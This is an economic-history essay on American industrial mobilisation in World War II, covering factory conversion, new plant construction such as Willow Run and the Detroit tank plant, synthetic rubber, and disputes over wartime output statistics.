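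The general shortage of machine tools ended before the war did. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* dates the first surpluses to 1942 and substantial ones to the middle of 1943. But a factory could still be short of specialized machines, such as special grinders, that surplus lathes could not replace. In late 1943, Chrysler's new Chicago engine plant had only about three-quarters of the tools it needed.

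### Trucks, tanks and aircraft engines

How long the other steps took depended mainly on how closely the new product resembled the old one. A military truck has much the same kind of frame, engine and axles as a civilian one, and a jeep is not very different. Carmakers could build both in existing space, with familiar parts and suppliers. Reed and colleagues write that converting a truck plant might require only a change of paint. The industry delivered 2.4 million military vehicles during the war.

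A tank had over 30,000 parts. An official of the War Production Board said that its tolerances, the permitted errors in the size of each part, made a car look as simple as a child's pedal car. A tank was also far heavier than a car, and carmakers had few buildings strong enough for assembling it. The Army had no design ready for mass production. Between 1920 and 1935 it had built just 35 tanks, using hand tools and a different design for each. The War Department turned first to locomotive makers, who could handle heavy, precise work but were used to building a few machines at a time. Carmakers were used to mass production but not to such heavy, precise work, and Chrysler did its tank work in a new plant.

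Aircraft engines looked more promising, since they have cylinders, pistons and crankshafts like car engines. Reuther argued that the same basic machines could make both, and that better tooling would achieve the finer tolerances. The work at Cadillac showed that he was partly right, but making individual parts to a finer standard is easier than producing complete engines in quantity. Ford began making Pratt & Whitney engines in 1941 in a plant built for the purpose, and the first test runs still showed how hard it was for car workers to meet aviation tolerances.

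Sometimes a firm could redesign the product to suit its own machines. A maker of handbag frames wanted to produce a loading device for a rapid-fire gun. The Army's version was a casting that needed milling and grinding, and the firm had neither kind of machine. It designed a pressed-steel version that it could make on its existing presses and that weighed half as much. The device worked when the Army tested it. Redesigning the product was probably the quickest route to conversion where possible, because it avoided the wait for tools almost entirely.

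Design changes could also force a factory to redo steps it had already completed. Ford spent 48,000 engineering hours and 290,000 retooling hours on 372 changes to the B-24 bomber. Later changes to the nose turret took another 208,000 retooling hours. Ford limited the disruption by building a fixed batch to the old design while it prepared for the next one. This kept the line moving, but the Army and its contractors then had to correct the older planes or accept them as they were.

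Retraining workers was usually quicker than converting machines. Skilled welders from car-body plants needed three to six weeks of training to qualify to weld stainless steel for aircraft exhausts. Managers and engineers had more to learn, and often learned it by visiting firms that already made the product. Some early contractors had so many visitors that they asked whether they were supposed to train other companies or produce weapons.

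### From an empty floor to full output

Wanek cites an estimate that 95.1 percent of the car industry was working on defence production by July 1942. The figure does not measure how much the industry was making.

If a company that does 90 percent car work and 10 percent defence work stops making cars and keeps its defence output the same, defence rises to 100 percent of its work. In the equation *E = K × h × q × s*, the share devoted to emergency goods (*s*) can jump almost immediately, while the hours that machines run (*h*) and output per hour (*q*) collapse. Emergency output catches up only as the new lines reach their planned rate. The car industry's defence work grew by 46 percent in the two months after the halt, but most of that growth probably came from lines that firms had been tooling since 1940 or 1941.

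The date of the first finished unit can mislead in the same way. At the conference in February 1942, a War Production Board official explained that a carmaker built its first tanks largely in its toolrooms, where skilled workers made parts in small numbers, while it was still studying the layout of the production line and moving machines into place. A company could therefore show a tank to photographers months before it could build tanks in quantity.

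Popular accounts tend to merge these dates into a single switch, as does the title of Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. But the article quotes Alvan Macauley, chairman of Packard and president of the carmakers' association, as saying that some firms already had war assignments under way, many at full speed. Packard itself had agreed in 1940 to make Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. A plant like that could turn entirely to war work within weeks of Pearl Harbor because it had started long before.

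The official histories suggest that conversion took longer. The Army Air Forces in World War II says that the aircraft programme was using only a fraction of the car industry's potential when Japan attacked, and that the industry was still converting in 1942. Tassava dates the industry's first substantial contribution to aircraft production to 1943, which implies a lag of roughly a year after the halt, even with the work that companies had done beforehand. The interval was similar in the First World War. The government decided in May 1917 to develop a standard aircraft engine, the Liberty, and Packard, Ford and other car firms made 13,500 of them before the armistice 18 months later. That period includes the design work, and Reed and colleagues caution that aircraft engines were then much closer to car engines than they later became.

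Outside the car industry, the well-known examples show the variety of firms that converted better than they show how quickly they did so. The chairman of the February 1942 conference listed a maker of orange squeezers that now produced gauges and a maker of hair curlers that now produced aircraft clamps, but he gave no contract dates or production rates. Eight gas-stove manufacturers pooled their factories to make rudders and tail surfaces because none could handle the order alone, but at that point they had yet to deliver. Firms that had made hardware and jukeboxes helped to produce almost 6.1 million carbines by the end of the war, but that total does not show how soon any of them reached their full production rate. Most converted firms outside the car industry made parts and left the hardest job, assembling the complete weapon, to other companies.

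A converted factory could be waiting for a patent licence as well as for machines. Two companies made nearly all landing-gear struts, the shock absorbers on an aircraft's wheels, and held all the patents. The Air Corps identified struts as a serious bottleneck in the autumn of 1940, and the government paid several tool companies to convert their factories. New suppliers eventually included Hughes Tool, A. O. Smith and Ford. Officials often had to put strong pressure on the established makers of such parts to accept new suppliers.

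Winchester was already an experienced gun maker when it received an "educational order" before the war, a small contract that paid a manufacturer to work out its methods and tooling for a weapon. Winchester estimated that this let it start full-scale production of the Army's M1 rifle a year earlier. A factory that had made civilian goods, such as jukeboxes, had far more to learn, so it was unlikely to reach full output of anything comparable within weeks.

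## Building new plants in a hurry

In 1940 the United States had hardly any munitions plants to expand or convert. In July of that year the entire industry could make 30 tons of smokeless powder and 12 tons of TNT a day. A single wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons of TNT a day at its peak, according to Hacker. The industry had shrunk after the First World War, as demand collapsed and Congress and the public turned against arms makers. DuPont, which had supplied 40 percent of the Allies' smokeless powder in that war, had since cut munitions to less than 2 percent of its operations.

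A few materials had the same problem. Before the war, Dow Chemical was the only American producer of magnesium, a light metal used in aircraft parts and incendiary bombs. Synthetic rubber depended on butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) points out that there was therefore little experience of making it and no civilian supply to divert.

Existing car factories were not large or strong enough for building tanks and heavy bombers. Wanek adds that a tank line needed a different layout and many more machine tools than a car line. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) concludes that conversion alone could not have produced all the munitions required.

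However, the number of new plants is a poor guide to how many the country strictly needed, because some of the building was a matter of choice. In 1940 Knudsen was still reluctant to cut car production, so he preferred a new tank plant to a converted one. The War Department also wanted new defence plants at least 200 miles from the country's borders, which ruled out most existing industrial areas.

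### Who carried the risk

An aircraft company that built a factory in the summer of 1940 risked having no use for it a year or two later, because the United States was not at war and the industry had been short of orders for most of its brief history. In August, seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33.

*The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes two obstacles to building new plants. Congress had just lowered the limit on profits from aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost. Tax law also made companies deduct the cost of a new plant over 16 to 20 years, while they wanted to deduct it over five years, or over the length of the emergency if that was shorter. Congress agreed to this in early October and replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits.

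Suppose a plant costs $10 million and the emergency lasts five years. The old rules let the company deduct about 5 percent of the cost from its taxable profits each year, or $2.5 million in total. The new rules let it deduct the full $10 million in that time. At an assumed tax rate of 50 percent, the change saves the company $3.75 million in tax during the emergency. But the company still has to recover the rest of the plant's cost from the price of the planes, and the deduction is worth nothing if it makes no profit.

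Many companies and banks would not accept even this smaller risk. The government then offered three other arrangements:

- The company could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and own the plant itself.
- It could borrow from a bank or from the Defense Plant Corporation, and the government would repay the full cost in at most five annual instalments. The government then took ownership unless the company wanted to buy the plant.
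- The government could pay for the plant from the start, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, and lease it to the company.

The third arrangement was the most common. The company risked almost no capital, and the government was left with a factory it might not need after the war. By February 1941, federal funding for new aircraft plants was almost ten times private investment. From 1940 to 1945, the government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

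Britain and France were the first to fund the expansion of American aircraft plants. By February 1941 they had committed $123 million to extending plants and speeding up production. Their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American programme of June 1940. According to the official history, this may have brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year. The American government got this head start at no cost, but a country that starts a ramp without foreign customers would not have it.

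Firms needed price and sales guarantees, as well as money for the factory, before they would make synthetic rubber, because natural rubber was cheap before the war. Streb found this when he compared the American and German programmes in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change*. American rubber makers worked under cost-plus contracts, in which the government covers the firm's costs and adds a fee. The German company I.G. Farben worked at fixed prices, and Streb found that it improved its efficiency more. Removing a firm's risk gets the plant built sooner, but probably weakens the firm's incentive to keep costs down.

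### From decision to planned rate

A building's completion date is a poor predictor of when the plant will reach full output. The dates below show each stage separately for three plants and one national programme.

| | Decision | Ground broken | First unit | Planned rate | Decision to planned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit tank plant | August 1940 | September 1940 | April 1941 | Early 1942 | About 18 months |
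| Fairfield shipyard, Baltimore | January 1941 | Early 1941 | December 1941 | About the end of 1942, judged by national tonnage | About 2 years |
| Willow Run bomber plant | November 1940 to March 1941 | April 1941 | Mid-1942 or September 1942 | March or April 1944 | 3 to 3½ years |
| Synthetic rubber | November 1940, cancelled, then January 1942 | 1942, for butadiene plants | Early 1943, for butadiene from the new plants | Approached in 1944 | Over 2 years from the second decision |

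The last dates are the least comparable. Detroit's is when the plant was fully running, the shipyard's is when merchant yards as a whole had passed the president's goal for 1942, and Willow Run's is when Ford reached its own target of a bomber an hour.

**Detroit.** The Army signed its contract with Chrysler on 15 August 1940 and received the first tank on 24 April 1941, according to WW2DB, a history database. Wanek says construction ran from September to April. Engineers worked out the factory layout while builders put up the walls in mud and snow. TACOM (2014), a brochure from the Army command that manages its tanks, credits Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, with the idea of a permanent plant designed for mass production. A single customer paid for the whole project, and Chrysler could start before anyone had settled how to share work among many firms.

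Chrysler finished its first tank in the same month as the building, so the tank was probably made largely in the toolroom. The plant took about nine more months to become fully operational. It needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures, and the Army's tank programme had lower priority for tools than the Navy and the Air Corps. Chrysler had also barely begun making the M3 tank when the Army replaced it with the M4. Keller recalled in 1948 that "we never once had all of the machine tools and equipment" the schedules called for. Even so, the Detroit plant and a second government-owned plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, made 35,371 tanks, over 40 percent of the wartime total.

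Roosevelt announced an emergency programme of 200 cargo ships in January 1941. Bethlehem Steel laid out a yard at Fairfield, in Baltimore, where it began the first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, on 30 April and delivered it eight months later. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 6 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping that year, and American merchant yards delivered about 8 million.

A shipyard needs less construction than a bomber plant because much of the work happens outdoors. Workers can also start on the first hull before the yard is finished. The Liberty ship was deliberately simple. It used an old type of steam engine because the Navy had first claim on turbines and gears, and many ordinary engineering firms could make the old type. Although the yard was new, it relied on existing plant, cutting and shaping its steel in a former railway-carriage works.

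**Willow Run.** Roosevelt approved an expansion of bomber production on 16 November 1940. Officials first planned two assembly plants, but realised in December that these would not be enough and brought in Ford. The Ann Arbor District Library's local history says that Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, five weeks after its first contract. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account from the Henry Ford museum, says that parts of the factory were in production that September. Workers poured the last concrete for the adjoining airfield on 4 December.

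Construction therefore took only five to eight months, even though the government enlarged the project along the way. The first plan was for Ford to make 100 sets of bomber parts a month for other companies to assemble. In 1941 the government raised this to 150 sets and 200 complete aircraft, and enlarged the plant by about 200 percent.

The remaining two years or more went on tooling, design changes and finding workers:

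- Ford needed more than 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that press metal into parts, or as many as for eight or nine changes of car model. Nine hundred people designed the critical tooling, working day and night. Ford chose hard steel dies over the soft ones normal in the aircraft industry. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* says that these proved more precise and longer lasting, but soft dies would presumably have been quicker to make.
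- The Army issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, before the plant had made a single bomber, and many more followed. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* reports that the later ones sometimes halted production.
- Ford, the federal government and several local officials assumed that workers would commute rather than move to the area. RallyPoint's *Land cleared for Ford's Willow Run plant* describes how the labour shortage eased after Ford recruited in the South and hired women, and after housing went up nearby. The workforce eventually passed 42,000.

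These problems overlapped, so the months of delay cannot be divided among them. A shortage of workers matters less while the dies are missing, and a design change can make finished dies useless.

Accounts differ on when Willow Run finished its first bomber and when it reached a rate of about one an hour. The first Ford-made bomber left the line within 14 months of ground-breaking, or by June 1942, according to the Washtenaw Voice, but other accounts date it to September. Ford was making a bomber every 63 minutes by March 1944, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. Another account from the museum dates this to April, when the plant made 453 bombers in 468 working hours. Willow Run probably met the government's 1941 plan somewhat earlier, since the plan was for only 350 bombers a month, including sets of parts.

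Willow Run, nicknamed "Willit Run?" at the time, was not much slower than other new bomber plants. The Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha plants, in the same programme, were running at 20 percent of capacity or less in December 1942. They were not due to reach full operation until late 1943, about three years after Roosevelt's approval. These plants are not fully independent evidence, since Tulsa and Fort Worth were meant to assemble parts from Ford. Three years looks like a normal time for a new heavy-bomber plant in this period to reach its planned production rate.

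### What new plants took from old ones

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Aircraft production in the first year of the war depended on existing factories that had been enlarged.

A comparison of conversion with greenfield building can easily overlook extensions to existing plants. In mid-1940 the seven largest airframe companies agreed to increase their floor space from about 8 million to more than 18 million square feet. All the major manufacturers preferred extending their plants to building elsewhere, partly because new plants might create new competitors. They also had good practical reasons. An extension adds to the plant stock, *K*, as a greenfield plant does, but the site already has foremen, toolmakers, suppliers and a product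 that works.

A greenfield plant has to get all of these from somewhere else. When the government wanted plants in the interior, manufacturers objected to leaving established centres of labour and technical skill, and Knudsen told the Army's chief of staff, "We can't move Detroit."

Officials partly avoided this by moving only final assembly to new plants. The new Omaha plant was to assemble medium bombers from parts made by Hudson, Chrysler and Goodyear. For the B-17 heavy bomber, Boeing shared its design with Douglas and Vega, which built it under licence. In both cases an existing company supplied the knowledge, and existing factories supplied many of the parts. Over time, the Detroit tank plant also came mainly to assemble components made in other factories.

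New plants also needed the same machine tools as converted ones. In August 1940, with many aircraft contracts still unsigned, the War Department let manufacturers start buying jigs, dies, tools and materials, which together cost more than the new buildings. This was sensible because finished factories would otherwise have stood empty until the tools and materials arrived.

Construction workers were the easiest input to find at first. When Chrysler broke ground in September 1940, the relief programmes still had plenty of people with construction experience. Spare labour was also plentiful when construction began at Willow Run, but it was gone by the time Ford needed tens of thousands of factory workers. This difference in timing probably explains part of the gap between 18 months at Detroit and more than three years at Willow Run. A bomber, with 1,225,000 parts, was also much harder to build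 than a tank, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to timing.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and almost all the rubber-growing areas of Southeast Asia soon afterwards, which cut off 97 percent of the American supply of natural rubber. The government responded by building 51 new synthetic rubber plants at a cost of about $700 million. Field thinks the programme started too late and chose the wrong raw material, although popular histories often call the result a miracle.

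He holds Jesse Jones largely responsible for the delay. Jones controlled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, so he could decide which new plants got federal money. By November 1940 the government had a basic design for a synthetic rubber programme, based on a proposal from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Jones cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on "expensive plants" outside an extraordinary emergency. He also claimed the country had enough natural rubber to last three years. He later agreed to a smaller programme, but work had not begun on any butadiene plants when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

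Officials estimated in September 1940 that the plants would take 18 months to build. On that estimate, plants begun in November 1940 would have opened around May 1942, just as the country needed them. But they would have been far too small, because the 1940 plan was for about 100,000 tons a year and the target had risen to 845,000 by September 1942. An early start would have helped mainly by letting engineers learn to run the process before the government built plants on a large scale.

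The federal lending system that got aircraft plants built quickly also delayed rubber production. With federal finance, a project doesn't depend on cautious private investors, but the official who approves the spending can be just as cautious.

Field's second criticism concerns the raw material. Butadiene could be made from petroleum or alcohol, and in both cases existing industry supplied the feedstock to a new plant. Standard Oil's design relied entirely on by-products of oil refining. In January 1942 the War Production Board ordered whisky distillers to switch 60 percent of their capacity to industrial alcohol, but in March it still expected almost all the butadiene to come from petroleum. In May it raised the amount of rubber to be made from alcohol to 220,000 tons a year, after finding distilling capacity it had overlooked.

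| New butadiene plants | Opened | Rated capacity, long tons a year | Output to June 1944, long tons | Output as a share of rated capacity since opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three using alcohol | February to August 1943 | 220,000 | 321,370 | About 130% |
| Two small ones using petroleum | April and May 1943 | 45,000 | 42,810 | About 80% |
| Two large ones using petroleum | February and April 1944 | 150,000 | 21,760 | About 40% |

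(The last column counts each plant's opening month as a full month.)

The alcohol plants opened 13 to 19 months after the January 1942 decision, close to the original estimate. The large petroleum plants took 25 months or more, and another petroleum plant did not open until August 1944. Field attributes the alcohol plants' faster opening to their simpler engineering and smaller need for equipment. Petroleum plants required many valves, pumps and heat exchangers, as well as stainless steel, and competed for these with refineries making aviation fuel.

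The table is somewhat unfair to the large petroleum plants, since it covers only their first few months, when any new plant runs badly. But early output mattered too. Alcohol plants made three-quarters of all the butadiene produced up to June 1944, enough for roughly 430,000 tons of synthetic rubber at the usual mix of three parts butadiene to one part styrene.

The alcohol route was quick because distilleries already existed and were making something the country could do without, and farmers had built up huge surpluses of grain during the Depression. Petroleum was cheaper in the long run, but speed mattered more in 1943.

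Refiners could also try to make butadiene in equipment they already had. All sources outside the plants in the table supplied 39,420 tons by June 1944, about 9 percent of the total, so converted refinery equipment supplied at most that much. Existing plants were therefore much more useful for making the feedstock than for making butadiene itself.

Field goes further and questions whether the country needed the petroleum plants to win the war. That is easier to question in hindsight. In early 1942 nobody knew which process would work at scale, and building both kinds of plant guarded against the failure of either. His case is stronger against the original reliance on petroleum alone, which lacked that protection and suited the oil companies' commercial interests.

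He also argues that buying natural rubber before the war would have been cheaper than any synthetic programme. The plants made about 1.34 million long tons during the war. At 20 cents a pound, the same amount of natural rubber would have cost about $600 million, plus $180 million for storage. He puts the cost of the synthetic programme at $2.16 billion, made up of $700 million for construction and two years of operation at $2 million a day.

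The gap is large enough that even sizable errors in the estimate would not close it, but it depends on the price of rubber. The extra purchase would have exceeded total US rubber imports in 1941, a record year for stockpiling, and Jones feared that growers would hold back rubber if he bid the price up. Field replies that growers had plenty of spare capacity and that Jones could have threatened them with synthetic competition. Shipping was also limited by 1941, so the United States would have had to buy most of the rubber earlier. The calculation also leaves out the fact that the synthetic plants kept some value after the war.

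Tyre output did not rise as much as the supply of synthetic rubber. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic with natural rubber for almost all products, and the mixture took up to a third more labour to process. From January to August 1944, a shortage of mills, the machines that mix the rubber before it goes into tyres, limited output, and unusable stocks of synthetic rubber piled up. The wartime director of rubber programmes said in 1945 that no military operation had been delayed for lack of rubber equipment. Field disputes this, and notes that the Army took delivery of some vehicles without tyres.

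The shortage also made it harder to staff other plants. To save tyres, the government rationed petrol nationwide and set a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which made it harder for people to get to work. This was probably a problem for plants like Willow Run, whose planners had expected workers to drive there.

### The limits of 1942

Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies. It declined after the third quarter of 1942 and continued to do so for the rest of the war.

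In April 1942 the War Production Board issued Conservation Order L-41, which banned most new civilian construction without the board's permission, apart from small jobs. The following month the board and the armed services set rules for war construction as well. A project had to be essential to the war and use the simplest construction that would do, and it could go ahead only if no existing building was suitable.

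Building new plants used steel, machinery and workers that could have gone straight into making weapons. In 1940 the government accepted this loss of current production because it was planning for a long war. By mid-1942 the case for new plants was weaker, since a plant begun then might not reach its planned rate until 1944 or 1945.

If the emergency will last another 36 months, a plant started now that takes 18 months to reach full output can run at that level for 18 months. A similar plant started a year later can do so for only six months, but needs just as much steel. A plant that takes three years to reach full output, as the bomber plants did, would produce almost nothing before the emergency ends, even if started now. The case for using the same materials in existing plants therefore gets stronger the later a new plant would be started.

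In July, a shortage of steel led the Maritime Commission, the civilian agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, to cancel a very large yard that the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins had begun in New Orleans. Existing yards could already use all the steel plate available, so another yard would have added no ships. Higgins then received a contract to build transport aircraft in the city. The aircraft plant cost more than $23 million and produced two planes before the war ended.

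By then the country seemed to have built too much of some kinds of plant. In May 1942 several major aircraft contractors, including Boeing and Lockheed, were working only five days a week at some of their factories. Companies had also learned to get far more output from each square foot than planners had expected. By 1943 the 16 tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but production peaked at about 4,000, and four of the plants had closed by the end of the year. The Army had cut its requirements, partly because of shortages of nickel, copper, aluminium and rubber, which more tank plants could not have relieved.

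New construction continued for products that no existing plant was suited to make, such as jet engines and some parts for the B-29 bomber. In 1944 the air force also approved two more plants for Rolls-Royce engines, knowing that the plants could not reach full production until some time in 1945. But it authorised more than $600 million for facilities in 1943 and 1944, and much of that went on retooling existing factories for newer models, which usually required no new building.

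## How the American wartime expansion divides between the sources

American war production in 1943 was about 36 times its 1939 level. The shares of that rise that came from idle resources, conversion, new plants and higher productivity are hard to determine because they depend on what is counted. The national accounts are a good starting point because they cover the whole economy.

### The whole economy, counted two ways

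Losman and colleagues give real national output and the war's share of it for the same three years. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for war output.

| Billions of 1982 dollars | 1939 | 1941 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 717 | 909 | 1,276 |
| War share | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| War output | 14 | 91 | 510 |
| All other output | 702 | 818 | 766 |

Between 1939 and 1943, total output rose by $560 billion and war output rose by $496 billion, so the economy grew enough to cover all the extra war production and leave $64 billion for everything else. The economic historian Harold Vatter, whom Losman and colleagues quote, thought nearly all the war output came from growth in total output and a fall in civilian investment. On Hugh Rockoff's very rough estimate, longer hours and higher employment explain about half of the wartime growth in total output, leaving the rest to new plant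 and higher productivity.

In proportional terms, economic growth looks much less important. The 36-fold rise in war output is the product of a 1.8-fold rise in total output and a 20-fold rise in the war's share of it. War output therefore doubled just over five times. The rising share accounts for 4.3 of those doublings, and growth in total output for only 0.8.

Both calculations are correct. The sum in dollars shows that the rest of the economy gave up nothing overall compared with 1939. The multiplication shows that war output could grow so much faster than the economy mainly because it started from almost nothing. A country that already devoted 5 percent of its output to the emergency could reach 40 percent with only an eightfold rise in that share.

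The comparison with 1939 understates how much civilian output the war displaced, though, because the economy was still depressed that year. If the United States had stayed at peace, kept its 1941 level of output and spent 2 percent of it on defence, civilians would have had $891 billion of output in 1943 rather than $766 billion. The $125 billion gap is about a quarter of that year's war output. With assumed growth of 3 percent a year after 1941, the gap would be about $180 billion, or 35 percent of war output. Both figures may be too high, since they assume that the recovery of 1941 would have happened without war orders.

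War output and other output both grew until around the end of 1941, when other output began to fall. In the two years to 1941, war output rose by $77 billion and all other output by $116 billion. In the next two years, war output rose by $420 billion, while all other output fell by $53 billion. Growth in total output still covered about seven-eighths of the increase in war output. Industry shifted further toward war work than the economy as a whole, and by 1944 more than half of the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts.

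### Higgs's objection to the output figures

Higgs argues that figures for real output mean very little for the war years. Statisticians calculate real output by adding up very different goods, each weighted by its price. In a working market, prices roughly reflect what goods are worth to buyers and what they cost to make. But from 1942 the government controlled most prices, banned the production of many consumer goods, and bought weapons with little regard to cost. Higgs says that adding bombers to bread at those prices produces a more or less arbitrary total.

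Munitions also became cheaper relative to other goods during the war. Suppose a bomber cost $400,000 in 1941 and $200,000 in 1943. A thousand bombers built in 1943 would add $400 million to that year's real output at 1941 prices, but only $200 million at 1943 prices. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, thought the Commerce Department had not dealt with this problem properly. He constructed several series of his own, and Higgs compares them with the official series and with Higgs's own index.

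| Real output, 1939 = 100 | 1941 | 1943 | 1946 | Treatment of military spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 | 127 | 178 | 153 | Counts all of it |
| Commerce Department, 1975 | 126 | 161 | 149 | Counts all of it |
| Kuznets, revised | 122 | 133 | 151 | Marks down overpriced war goods and omits soldiers' pay and keep |
| Kuznets, peacetime concept | 122 | 118 | 147 | Counts only additions to the stock of military capital |
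| Higgs | 119 | 102 | 145 | Counts none of it |

The figures from Losman and colleagues match the first row, which shows the fastest wartime growth. Higgs excludes all military spending because he considers it a cost of protecting the economy, like maintenance, rather than something people value for its own sake. He concedes that his index deducts a little too much, since some wartime buildings and equipment later produced civilian goods.

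Higgs also disputes the common belief that Americans consumed more during the war. On the standard figures, real consumption was slightly higher in 1943 than in 1941. But official price indexes left out black-market prices and declining quality, so they understated inflation. Using a price index by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, Higgs finds that consumption per person fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and had not recovered by 1945. Private investment fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943. Disabling injuries per hour worked in factories rose by more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943.

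In his wartime writings, Kuznets argued that in a struggle for national survival, winning is at least as important an end as individual welfare, so weapons should count as final output for as long as the struggle lasts. Higgs answers that weapons are a form of maintenance, and that needing more of them in wartime does not make them final output.

Vatter made a different point in a letter to Higgs. The civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944, so consumption per civilian held up better than consumption per person. With about 130 million civilians in 1941, this correction would cancel most or all of the fall that Higgs finds over those three years, provided the figures include little consumption by soldiers. Higgs accepts the point but finds it unsettling, because it implies that sending millions of men away made civilians better off. He also thinks the figure for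 total consumption is too high.

Other economists have replied that the standard figures are a fair measure of production, even if they are a poor guide to welfare. Higgs rejects this too. He argues that economics deals with what people value, and that production can't be added up meaningfully without market prices.

Higgs's case is strongest on living standards, but where the bombers came from is a separate question from whether they made anyone better off. He accepts the physical totals, which include 297,000 aircraft and 17.4 million rifles, carbines and sidearms, and he says the command economy worked in that it produced what the authorities demanded.

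Higgs's index also supports part of the accounting in dollars. It puts non-military output in 1943 about 2 percent above its 1939 level, so the country produced its weapons on top of roughly the civilian output of 1939. The index differs more from the first table after 1941, showing a 14 percent fall in non-military output by 1943, compared with about 6 percent in the table. In 1982 dollars, a 14 percent fall would be about $120 billion, or well over a quarter of the rise in war output over those two years. If Higgs is right, diversion supplied about twice as much of the increase in war output after 1941 as the standard figures imply.

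### Which factories made which products

Counting each product separately avoids having to combine unlike goods, such as bombers and bread, in one total. But few weapons came entirely from converted plants or entirely from new ones, so it is still hard to attribute their production to either source.

Wanek finds that converted factories made most of the trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous goods, while munitions needed new plants. Aircraft, tanks and warships needed both converted and new plants. Among the smaller converted firms, Losman and colleagues mention silverware makers that produced surgical instruments, a refrigerator maker that produced machine guns, and a burial vault maker that produced 100-pound bombs.

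The last column of the table below gives the share of national capacity that the Defense Plant Corporation had financed by the end of the war. The figures come from Jesse Jones of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation.

| Product | Where most final production took place | What existing or converted plant contributed | Defense Plant Corporation's share of capacity, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks and jeeps | Converted car and truck factories | Nearly everything | – |
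| Ammunition and explosives | New government-owned plants | Managers and skilled staff from existing firms | – |
| Tanks | New tank plants, with locomotive works | Components | – |
| Aircraft | Enlarged aircraft factories, then new assembly plants as well | Parts from car companies and many smaller firms | 71%, including engines |
| Aircraft engines | Enlarged engine factories and new plants, some run by carmakers | Some parts made on retooled car machinery | Included above |
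| Merchant ships | New and existing yards | Engines from ordinary engineering firms | – |
| Warships | Existing naval yards, with government-funded additions | Much of the yard capacity | – |
| Synthetic rubber | New plants | Alcohol from converted distilleries | 96% |
| Magnesium | New plants | Dow Chemical's experience as the only pre-war producer | 90% |
| Aluminium | Existing and new plants | A substantial pre-war industry | 58% for metal, nearly 50% for fabrication |

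A tank made by a car company did not necessarily come from a converted car factory. Wanek reports that plants run by the car industry made 47,203 of the 88,410 American tanks, or just over half. Three-quarters of those 47,203 came from two government-owned plants, one run by Chrysler in Detroit and the other by Fisher Body. The car industry supplied its managers, engineers and production methods, but most of its tanks did not come from former car factories.

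Aluminium's share is probably lower than magnesium's because more of the aluminium industry existed before the war. In 1941 the government was planning seven aluminium plants that would add 600 million pounds a year to an existing capacity of 800 million. The magnesium industry had only one company to build on.

Some new plants replaced lost supply instead of adding to it. The government financed almost all synthetic rubber capacity, but output of rubber products only doubled between 1939 and 1944. Most of the synthetic rubber replaced natural rubber that the country could no longer import.

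As of October 1941, the carmakers planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and the other 38 percent in converted car factories. This is still the best single figure on the balance between conversion and new plant. Wanek takes it from a history that the War Production Board compiled in 1944.

The converted share probably rose once car production stopped and freed more floor space, though the October figures can't show by how much. They also cover only one industry, which took on some of the heaviest and most complicated weapons. The converted share was probably far higher among firms that made instruments or metal furniture.

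The Defense Plant Corporation's spending gives a similar picture of how much new capacity the carmakers received. The War Department sponsored $1.53 billion of the corporation's projects, and Wanek ties $767 million of that, about half, directly to carmakers.

Contracts, finance, floor space and output measure different things:

- A **contract** shows which company is responsible for the finished product, but much of the work may happen elsewhere. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies were taking part in the car industry's defence work, many of them small makers of components. If a new plant holds a $100 million contract and buys $40 million of parts from converted factories, the contract figures credit everything to the new plant, although it did only 60 percent of the work.
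- **Finance** shows who paid. Some of the machines that the Defense Plant Corporation bought went into buildings that private firms already owned. Its 71 percent share of aircraft and engine capacity therefore does not mean that 71 percent of capacity was in greenfield plants.
- **Floor space** shows how much room a plant has, even if it is waiting for tools or running one shift. The new bomber plants were large and mostly idle at the end of 1942.
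- **Output** is what the armed forces needed, but it usually comes from several plants at once, so dividing it between them requires a record of who made each part.

No available figure divides the whole wartime output of finished weapons between converted and new plants, but the evidence supports a rough division. Conversion dominated where the military product resembled a civilian one or where a small firm could make a single part, while new plants dominated in chemicals, light metals and explosives. For the large weapons between these two groups, new or enlarged plants did much of the assembly, and converted factories supplied many of the parts.

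### What grew before full employment and what grew after

The Federal Reserve's production indexes, which Losman and colleagues reproduce, show how far each industry had got before the economy ran short of workers.

| 1939 = 100 | 1941 | 1942 | Wartime peak | Share of the rise reached in 1941 | Share of the rise reached in 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 424 | 2,167 | 3,803 (1943) | 9% | 56% |
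| Shipbuilding | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 (1943) | 16% | 58% |
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,706 | 2,842 (1943) | 19% | 59% |
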